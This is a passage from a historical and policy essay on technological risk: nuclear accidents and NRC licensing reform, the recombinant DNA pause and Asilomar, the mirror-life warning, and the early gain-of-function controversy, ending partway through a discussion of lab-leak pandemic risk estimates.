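Two months after the NRC distanced itself from the study, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and the public received very little radiation. Rasmussen's team had warned about this kind of accident, in which human error makes a small leak worse.

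President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. In its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the commission accepted that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the cooling on, but did not think this explained much. The operators' training had hardly covered serious accidents. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and no instrument showed directly that the water was turning to steam.

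Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at the company that supplied the reactor had described a similar incident in which operators at another plant wrongly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged the company to send clear instructions, but it sent none. GAO, the American government's auditor, reported in *Three Mile Island* that the regulator, the NRC, had also known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

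Engineers had assumed that a reactor designed to survive the largest pipe break could survive any smaller one. But automatic equipment deals with a large break in seconds, while a small one develops slowly and leaves people time to make mistakes. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the fundamental problems were more with people and organizations than with equipment. Within the year, American utilities set up a joint institute to inspect one another's plants and circulate reports of incidents. Their reactors ran at less than 60% of capacity around 1980 and at about 90% by the early 2000s, so better management does not seem to have reduced output.

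### Chernobyl and safety culture

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 had two serious design faults. In most reactors, the nuclear reaction slows down when the cooling water boils, but in this one it could speed up. The control rods, which operators lower into the core to stop the reaction, also had graphite sections at the end. If the rods had been fully raised, lowering them for an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the reaction in the bottom of the core.

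Soviet officials told an international meeting that August that the operators had broken the rules. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that promotes and inspects nuclear power, largely accepted this at first. The group revised its view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which reported that some of the supposed violations had not broken any rules. It still criticized the operators for changing a test procedure on the spot while the reactor was unstable, but it gave much more weight to the reactor's design.

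Engineers at another plant of the same type, Ignalina in Lithuania, had discovered the control-rod problem in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes but made none, apparently because people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 had also exposed weaknesses in the design, but the staff at Chernobyl never learned its cause. The Soviet regulator had approved the reactors even though they violated many of the country's own standards. After the explosion, engineers made the shutdown system faster and changed the fuel and the core to make the reaction more stable.

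The advisory group introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986 for what had been missing, and developed it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). It covers the attitudes and practices that make safety a priority for everyone from the operators to the regulator. The idea is useful but hard to test, because investigators can nearly always find a poor safety culture after an accident. It also did not prevent the disaster at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. In 2008 engineers at the plant's operator calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there, far above the plant's defences. Managers asked for more research, and a wave nearly that high flooded the plant in March 2011.

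### Nuclear waste

Used fuel remains dangerous for many thousands of years. In 1957 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called deep burial promising and suggested salt formations. Geologists still had much to learn about how water and heat would affect a particular site, but the main obstacle has been political. Congress promised in 1982 that the government would start taking fuel from power stations by 1998. In 1987 it limited the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which Nevada opposed, and the Obama administration stopped the project in 2010. The government has paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for failing to take the fuel.

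Finland gave local councils a veto over hosting a nuclear waste repository. The municipality of Eurajoki, which already had reactors, agreed to accept the repository, and parliament approved the choice in 2001. The Finnish government had a better way of obtaining consent than the American government did, although its geologists did not have better science.

### Atoms for Peace and the spread of weapons

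Power reactors also make plutonium, which a country can separate from the used fuel and use in bombs. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. This policy, Atoms for Peace, led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957. The United States trained foreign scientists and exported research reactors to dozens of countries. Yet the American plan of 1946 was based on the assumption that inspectors could not prevent countries from using their own nuclear plants to make weapons, so the government was now relying on an arrangement its own advisers had rejected.

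Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States provided heavy water to run it, in return for a promise of peaceful use. Neither country insisted on international inspections. India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel and in May 1974 tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common rules for nuclear exports in 1978.

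The IAEA's inspections became stricter in stages. In the 1960s they covered only particular reactors and materials, usually imported ones. From the early 1970s, members of the treaty without nuclear weapons had to declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors checked the accounts by counting, weighing and sampling, and used seals and cameras between visits. Measurement error limits what these checks can detect. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1% amounts to 80 kilograms, ten times the quantity the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

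A larger weakness was that inspectors concentrated on what governments had declared. Iraq was a party to the treaty and accepted regular inspections while secretly working on a bomb, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA already had the right to request special inspections of undeclared sites but had rarely used it. After the discovery in Iraq, it began to test dust and other samples for traces of secret nuclear work, and in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and short-notice access to more places. More than 140 states now have such an agreement in force.

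Part of the delay came from waiting for better sampling technology, but most of it came from governments that did not want foreign inspectors. Atoms for Peace may also have had benefits that are hard to measure, because countries that accepted help also accepted some inspections, and most countries with nuclear power have never built a bomb.

### The cost of using too little nuclear power

If governments had waited until they understood the risks, people would still have needed electricity, and most of it would have come from burning fuel. In *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (2020), Hannah Ritchie of the research site Our World in Data compared energy sources by the deaths they cause through accidents and air pollution. The last column applies her rates to a large power station that produces 7.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year.

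| Source | Deaths per TWh | Deaths per year from one large station |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | About 194 |
| Gas | 2.8 | About 22 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | About 0.2 |

The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but estimates of deaths from Chernobyl range from a few thousand to about 60,000. Using the highest estimate would add roughly 0.6 deaths per TWh and still leave nuclear power well below gas. The figures for coal and gas come from European power stations and leave out climate change. None of the figures includes the risk that civil programmes will help spread nuclear weapons, which might matter more than accidents.

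Even by the AEC's most alarming unpublished estimates, coal was not clearly safer than nuclear power. The 1960s update included a worst case of perhaps 45,000 deaths. If every reactor had such an accident once in 500 years, the average would be 90 deaths a year per reactor, less than half the figure for the coal station. Many people would reasonably consider one accident that killed 45,000 people worse than the same number of deaths spread over centuries, and it would also make a large area uninhabitable. But regulators at the time also understood the risks of coal poorly and could not have made the comparison properly, because the best evidence on long-term deaths from fine particles in the air dates from the 1990s.

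Poor knowledge of risk made some people too confident and others too fearful. Engineers who trusted the figure of one in a million paid too little attention to small failures. The public knew Brookhaven's worst case but had no believable estimate of its probability, and the AEC's secrecy gave people a reason to distrust its reassurances. The damage is clearest in decisions about existing reactors. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's closure of nuclear plants after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal replaced part of the lost output. Japanese authorities attribute one death to radiation from Fukushima and more than 2,000 to the evacuation and the hardship that followed.

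Both fear and economics contributed to the decline. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, and orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, interest rates were high and construction costs had risen sharply. Stricter safety rules added to those costs, but historians and economists disagree about how much.

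### American licensing reform since 2025

In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for the decline in new reactors. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) explains that the order contrasted the 133 civilian reactors authorized between 1954 and 1978 with the two new ones that had since entered operation. The order directed the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to weigh economic and security benefits alongside safety. It set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050.

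Executive Order 14300 allowed 18 months for a complete rewrite of the regulations, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, so the deadline was 23 November 2026. The NRC has not met it. In March it expected to have published 21 proposed rules by the end of July, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But in September its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

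Some important rule changes are final. In March the NRC approved Part 53, an optional route for licensing new kinds of reactor. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that risk assessment is mostly supplementary under the older rules but central to Part 53, so the method the NRC nearly abandoned in 1979 now has more influence than ever. In October the NRC allowed companies to reuse safety data from military and Energy Department projects. New time limits on contested licensing hearings apply to cases announced from 3 December, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) lists limits of 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on complexity, and says that licensing standards have not changed.

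Other parts remain proposals, including the broad overhaul of licensing and oversight that Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes. The most disputed proposal would end the 50-year-old principle of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are already below the legal limits, as the Associated Press' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) reported in July. The principle rests on the assumption that every dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer. Researchers have not settled whether it is true, because any effect of very small doses is too slight to detect among cancers with other causes. Nieh (2026) refused a senator's request to allow more than 45 days for public comment.

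The order's supporters can point to faster decisions and new reactors. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new designs of very small reactor that achieved a chain reaction in 2026. However, these were physics tests, which give little evidence of how safely such reactors will run over decades. The private developers in the Energy Department's pilot programmes worked under that department's authorization, without an NRC licence.

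Critics worry about whether the NRC can notice problems. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell as saying that the agency has lost its most experienced people. In November the NRC also moved to narrow the role of its independent committee of safety advisers, whose members had debated the danger of a molten core in 1966. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) explains that the committee would lose its regular reviews of safety research and its right to a reply within 90 days when it recommends a new rule. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The committee would still examine novel designs, and the NRC could still ask for its advice. But the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl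 happened after warnings had failed to reach people who would act on them, so removing a formal channel for warnings saves little and is riskier than it seems.

### Which delays came from missing knowledge?

| Development | Date | Years after Obninsk | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| American liability law | 1957 | 3 | Little delay, because investors needed it |
| Full probabilistic risk assessment | 1975 | 21 | Missing methods and operating data, and the AEC's reluctance to publish bad news |
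| Serious study of operator error | 1979 | 25 | Companies and regulators did not act on earlier incidents |
| International attention to safety culture | 1986 | 32 | Soviet institutions ignored known faults |
| Additional Protocol on inspections | 1997 | 43 | Governments resisted intrusive inspections, and sampling methods were new |
| Approval of Finland's repository | 2001 | 47 | Gaps in geology at first, then the need for local consent |

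Risk assessment is the clearest case of missing knowledge. General Electric tried to estimate accident probabilities for military reactors around 1950 but had too little operating experience and computing power. Much of the operating data could come only from running reactors, so waiting would not have supplied it. Utilities could have spent longer learning from smaller plants, consistent with Collingridge's advice to prefer small units. Instead, within about a decade of Shippingport's opening, American companies were ordering reactors more than ten times as powerful.

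The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 involved risks that some experts already understood. An engineer had described the mistake that the Three Mile Island operators would make, and Soviet designers had known about the flaw in the control rods for three years before Chernobyl. More research would probably not have prevented either accident unless someone had also had the duty and authority to act on it.

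## Two pauses called by scientists: recombinant DNA and mirror organisms

Biologists have twice called for a halt to some of their own research before anyone had come to harm. Unlike the engineers who foresaw the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, they could stop the work because they were the ones doing it. In 1974, American molecular biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different organisms. Fifty years later, a group of scientists, some of whom had hoped to build a mirror organism, asked that nobody ever do so. A mirror organism is a hypothetical living cell made from molecules of the opposite handedness to those of all known life.

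### The letter of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a simple way to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria, so many more laboratories could soon attempt similar experiments. Biologists at a conference that summer voted to alert the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee.

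The committee published its letter in July 1974. The eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had more to lose from a pause than almost anyone. They asked scientists to hold off on two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and those that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. Other work could continue, though they advised care with animal DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, to draw up guidelines, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975, so scientists knew roughly when the pause would end. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

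### How the Asilomar meeting matched containment to risk

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), which the organizers published that June, concluded that most recombinant DNA work could go ahead, provided that containment matched the estimated risk. The organizers admitted that the first estimates would be partly intuitive, and they wanted precautions to be strictest at first and to change as knowledge improved.

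| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes, if the result is unlikely to be more harmful | Restricted access, no sucking up liquids by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces spray |
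| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals or birds, which may contain unknown viruses | Gloves, air pressure lower than outside so that leaks flow inwards, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, bacteria that cannot grow outside the laboratory |

The meeting deferred some experiments because no existing laboratory seemed safe enough for them. Scientists were not to copy DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins, or to grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

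The most useful new idea was to weaken the bacteria. Berg and colleagues expected specially bred strains to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", and they wanted scientists to share these strains freely. The NIH guidelines issued in June 1976 required such strains for many experiments and allowed no more than one bacterium in 100 million to survive under natural conditions. At that limit, a spill of one millilitre of dense culture, which contains about a billion bacteria, would leave about ten survivors, while a spill of ten litres would leave about 100,000. Laboratories therefore still needed walls and filters, and the volume of a culture still mattered.

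Breeding the weakened bacteria took longer than expected. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, produced a strain that needed nutrients it could rarely find outside a laboratory and that died in contact with bile. Some experiments had to wait until the NIH approved the strain late in 1976.

### What biologists learned afterwards

The pause lasted about eight months and produced very little evidence about the danger. Berg and colleagues wrote that little was known about how well laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect animals. They noted that molecular biologists did not usually do such experiments and would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

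Most of the evidence came over the next few years, while research continued under the guidelines. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes scientists accidentally added. After decades in laboratories, it could hardly establish itself in the human gut. Much of the evidence for this was older than the pause, but nobody had asked the people who had it. Scientists working under the strictest containment also gave mice bacteria carrying the genes of polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily. They reported in 1979 that the genes were far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules that year and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

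This was close to what Collingridge recommended. The rules were strict while nobody knew the risk, and officials could easily loosen them. James Watson, who had signed the letter of 1974, later called the moratorium a mistake because the danger had proved slight. But he was relying on evidence that nobody had put together in 1974, and the moratorium delayed some experiments by a year or two. Because the danger was slight, the episode is weak evidence that the same rules would have contained a serious one.

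### Weapons, the public and money

The organizers at Asilomar confined the discussion to accidents and left biological weapons to governments. This seemed reasonable because a treaty banning those weapons took effect a month after the meeting. But the Soviet Union had joined the treaty while setting up a large secret weapons programme, whose scientists later used genetic engineering to make pathogens resistant to antibiotics. A voluntary pause among scientists who published their work could not have prevented that work.

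The public had little say either. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says that technical questions dominated the meeting and that nobody discussed whom the technology would affect. Nobel laureates argued on both sides. According to Campos, the participants began to work out guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability and laboratory leaks.

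In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments within the city and appointed a panel of residents, none of them molecular biologists, to study the issue. Early in 1977 the panel recommended letting the work proceed with a few additional safeguards, so consulting the public delayed the universities' research by several months but did not end it.

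Berg and colleagues treated industrial use as a longer-term problem, but it came quickly. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and it eventually earned about $250 million. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH guidelines appeared. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money. Companies mostly followed them voluntarily, and Congress considered several bills to make them compulsory but passed none. In early 1977, a San Francisco team competing to copy the insulin gene used a carrier the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

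### Handedness and the defences of living things

A left hand has the same parts as a right hand but does not fit into a right-hand glove. Many molecules also come in two mirror-image forms, a property called chirality or handedness. The proteins in all known life consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. Nobody knows why life has this arrangement.

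Handedness matters because molecules in the body recognize one another largely by shape. People can taste left-handed glucose but cannot digest it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Drug makers find this useful because a mirror-image drug can last longer in the body and is less likely to provoke an immune reaction. One such drug, etelcalcetide, treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients. A drug cannot reproduce, so the dose limits any harm it does. The same resistance to being recognized or broken down might be dangerous in a mirror bacterium, which could multiply.

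Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, expect the immune system to fail against mirror bacteria at several stages. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and in a healthy person immune cells destroy them. These cells detect invaders partly with receptors that fit molecules of the usual handedness. To produce many kinds of antibody, the body must also cut an invader's proteins into fragments, and in experiments, mirror proteins have resisted being cut. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Ornes that he was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he considered how much has to happen before the body makes them.

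Outside the body, viruses and single-celled predators kill enormous numbers of bacteria. A virus copies its genes using the bacterium's machinery, which in a mirror bacterium would have the wrong handedness. Predators might be unable to digest mirror bacteria, and most of the antibiotics that other microbes produce might not work on them. But much of the food in the environment would also have the wrong handedness, so mirror bacteria might grow slowly. The ecological danger depends on whether facing fewer threats would make up for having less usable food. Adamala and colleagues do not claim to know that it would, but they say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

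If Adamala and colleagues are right, weakened strains, the method that worked for recombinant DNA, would fail for mirror organisms. Weakening a strain reduces the number of organisms that survive an accident, which helps only if a few survivors are nearly harmless. Ten surviving organisms with no natural enemies might eventually do as much damage as ten million. They add that evolution or human error could defeat built-in safeguards, and that someone could deliberately remove them. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. In Bostrom's terms, the first release would be an extreme transition risk.

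### Why the warning took 32 years

Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that a mirror organism would be safe from attack by ordinary life. Few biologists pursued this because such organisms seemed impossibly remote. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the foundation then made two grants totalling nearly $4 million for designing, building and "safely" deploying mirror cells. Agencies in China and Germany also funded mirror biology research.

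John Glass, who attended the meeting and works on synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were there. Chemists and biologists didn't know how much progress the other group had made. The organizers of Asilomar had described the same gap between specialities in 1975.

Open Philanthropy, a charity now called Coefficient Giving, was already collecting research on catastrophic biological risks when it began to support the biologist Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries about mirror life to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman could not reassure him, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists Relman consulted. In late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group tried systematically to refute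 the idea that mirror cells would threaten humanity. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared in one of the grants of 2019.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries published their conclusions in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. Most had been sceptical at the start. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows them to be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They wanted research on mirror-image drugs and most research on synthetic cells to continue without new restrictions, but proposed controls on a few materials that would bring someone much closer to making a complete mirror organism.

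So most of the relevant knowledge existed before the work had gone far, but it was spread across several disciplines, and no one was responsible for combining it. Including even one immunologist on the 2019 panel might have fixed that, whereas more research in immunology would not have.

### From a warning to rules

The response was unusually quick. A second meeting at Asilomar took place in February 2025, and almost 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not be severely dangerous. Two of the *Science* authors wrote in Think Global Health that all the research they knew of that aimed to create mirror life had stopped. Conferences followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, in Manchester that September and in Singapore in September 2026. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several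 other funders have said they will not fund work leading to a mirror microbe.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the secretary-general, warned of extraordinarily high risks and proposed a global forum on how to govern them. The board's *Mirror Life* argues that international safeguards should be in place well before anyone can make a mirror organism. In July the United States banned federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms as part of a wider policy on gain-of-function research.

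None of this amounts to a worldwide ban. The Straits Times notes that many of the restrictions apply only to public funding, so they do not cover privately funded research. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* adds that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025, but it did not settle the scientific question and was not meant to. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the Academies' account of the workshop, records individual speakers' views without endorsing them. Some speakers wanted clear technical milestones at which research would stop for a review. Another thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk, and several stressed how little evidence there was. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which requested the workshop, is a non-profit that grew out of the warning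 and receives money from Coefficient Giving.

RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published in November 2026, says that scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years. The *Science* article had given the same range, so RAND's figure may not be independent evidence. A prediction that far ahead could easily be wrong in either direction. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that sufficiently powerful AI could shorten the wait considerably.

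### Scientists who think the danger overstated

Some scientists think the discussion is premature. One of the researchers questioned for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) took the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody had come close to making such an organism. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life is about number 382 on his list of things that could harm humanity. Even so, at the National Academies workshop, Ellington suggested a possible red line.

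The most detailed criticism comes from Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules. Zhu (2025) agrees that nobody should create anything that endangers health or the environment, but considers mirror organisms far beyond present science. He fears that limits on basic research would delay new drugs, more durable ways of storing data in DNA and enzymes that break down plastic. He argues that it would have been premature to ban gene copying over hypothetical dangers long before it gave patients insulin. The history of recombinant DNA only partly supports him, because biologists suspended some of that work in 1974 and genetically engineered insulin still went on sale in 1982.

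Zhu also argues that the immune system might respond more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than to a single mirror protein. Bacteria carry sugar chains called glycans, whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins or DNA, and the immune system can already recognize glycans of either handedness. This objection is serious because much of the evidence for immune failure comes from isolated molecules. Researchers can test part of it without building a mirror organism, by exposing immune cells to mirror-image glycans. Adamala and colleagues also favour studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system.

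The two sides are closer on policy than they appear. If Zhu is right that nobody could build a mirror bacterium for decades, a ban on building one would hinder almost no research until then. They disagree mainly about research that could lead to either drugs or mirror organisms, especially a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Adamala would stop short of building that machinery, while Zhu wants to build it because he thinks it would greatly speed up drug discovery. Sven Klussmann, who founded a company to develop mirror-molecule drugs, also warned against restricting research too early, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

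Zhu proposes updating the rules as knowledge grows. His checkpoint would be the first living cell of ordinary handedness built from its parts, because a mirror version would be much harder to build, leaving time to legislate. In *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel suggest several "evidence gates", milestones that would trigger a new review, while restricting work on anything that can copy itself.

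Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue against waiting for signs of danger, because there are few reliable early warnings and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Treaties and laws also take years to negotiate. Zhu's checkpoint may be nearer than he expected. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, though it was not alive in the usual sense. A checkpoint can work only if governments have agreed in advance what will happen when someone reaches it.

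### When can scientists stop their own field?

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Mirror organisms, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | Laboratories able to use the new method, nearly all of them academic | Eventually, anyone who could afford the work, including companies and governments |
| How far off the danger was | The experiments were already possible | Probably 10 to 30 years |
| Money at stake | Little at first, but a great deal within a few years | Little in the organism itself, more in drugs made from mirror molecules |
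| When the pause ends | After the meeting, about eight months later | Only if evidence shows that mirror organisms would be safe |
| How to measure the risk | Experiments with weakened bacteria behind physical barriers | Experiments with separate molecules, because testing the whole organism would mean creating it |
| Main result so far | Time to write rules, and the idea of weakened strains | Time, and wide agreement on the aim |

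Both pauses began more successfully than the physicists' secrecy pact of 1939, partly because of who proposed them. Most of the leading recombinant DNA researchers signed the 1974 letter, and they could still publish their other work. The mirror-life warning came partly from people who were giving up their own projects. Other scientists therefore had little reason to suspect either group of trying to hold back a rival.

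A pause is also easier to achieve when scientists and companies have little to lose by stopping. In 1974 a biologist who complied lost a few months, and there were no investors to object. Had the same letter appeared in 1978, companies would have had to stop work on insulin to comply. Mirror organisms have no industry behind them yet. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford and one of the 38 authors, estimated in an interview with Stanford University (2024) that an attempt to build a mirror cell would cost about $500 million, more than 100 times the American grants of 2019. Nobody could easily raise that much without a large funder noticing, so a promise by the main funders not to pay is a real obstacle.

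The obstacle will shrink if the work gets cheaper, as the UN board expects. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each group able to build a mirror bacterium decides independently and has a 95% chance of holding back. The chance that all hold back is about 60% with ten such groups, but less than 1% with 100. A single defector could be enough to cause harm with mirror life, whereas in 1974 one would probably have done no damage, because the experiments turned out to be fairly safe.

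A voluntary pause is therefore most useful while few people can break it, as a way to gain time for rules that can bind everyone else. The NIH had guidelines in force less than two years after the 1974 letter. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States negotiate with China in particular, avoid secrecy and commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. Such an agreement would need a way to check compliance, which nobody has yet worked out. The pause would also be a good time to test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, since the results could either convince doubters that the ban is justified or show that part of it is unnecessary.

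## Gain-of-function research: rules written after the experiments

Much gain-of-function research is uncontroversial, such as giving yeast the ability to make a malaria drug. The dispute concerns experiments that might make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Unlike the biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA and mirror organisms, influenza researchers stopped only after they had done the experiments that alarmed people. The American government, which had helped pay for those experiments, has been writing and revising its rules ever since.

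### The Fink report and the H5N1 experiments

The US government had a good description of the problem by 2004. In 2001, Australian researchers working on pest control had reported accidentally making a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and someone had mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. A committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, then listed seven kinds of experiment that scientists should submit for review before starting. They included making a pathogen easier to transmit, changing which species it infects and making it resistant to vaccines. The government followed the committee's advice to create a national advisory board on biosecurity, but it did not require anyone to review the seven kinds of experiment.

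In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists often use ferrets in place of people to study influenza. H5N1 seldom infects humans, but about 60% of the people with confirmed infections had died. A team under Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done similar work. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, both teams had NIH funding.

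Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments clearly belonged on Fink's list. In December 2011 the advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat them. The following month, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work. The pause eventually lasted a year, but the experiments that prompted it were already finished. The board changed its mind in March 2012, after the teams had revised their papers, though six of its 18 voting members still opposed full publication of Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

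In the same week as the board's reversal, the government issued its first general policy on dual-use biology. Agencies had to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. If milder measures were not enough, the government could classify the research or stop funding it (FAS, 2012). More rules followed in February 2013. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) described them as a direct response to the H5N1 controversy. Researchers had resumed their work the month before (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). A September 2014 policy required scientists to alert their institutions to possible dual-use work on the same 15 agents (The Scientist, *Dangerous Research Regs Released*). The list did not include the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

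Accidents prompted the next change. In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and that it had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. According to Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues, the pause was to last until more was known about the work's risks and usefulness.

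### How likely is a pandemic from a laboratory?

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the risk in 2014, and Fouchier published a very different one in January 2015. All three used the same accident records and the same method, multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that the worker then passes it on and starts an outbreak.

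The records came from American laboratories licensed to hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Between 2004 and 2010 these laboratories reported 11 infections among their workers, four of them at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. With an average of 292 laboratories over seven years, or 2,044 laboratory-years, the four infections amount to about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infection would spread widely at 5% to 60%. An ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*, gives their result as a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory-year of a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

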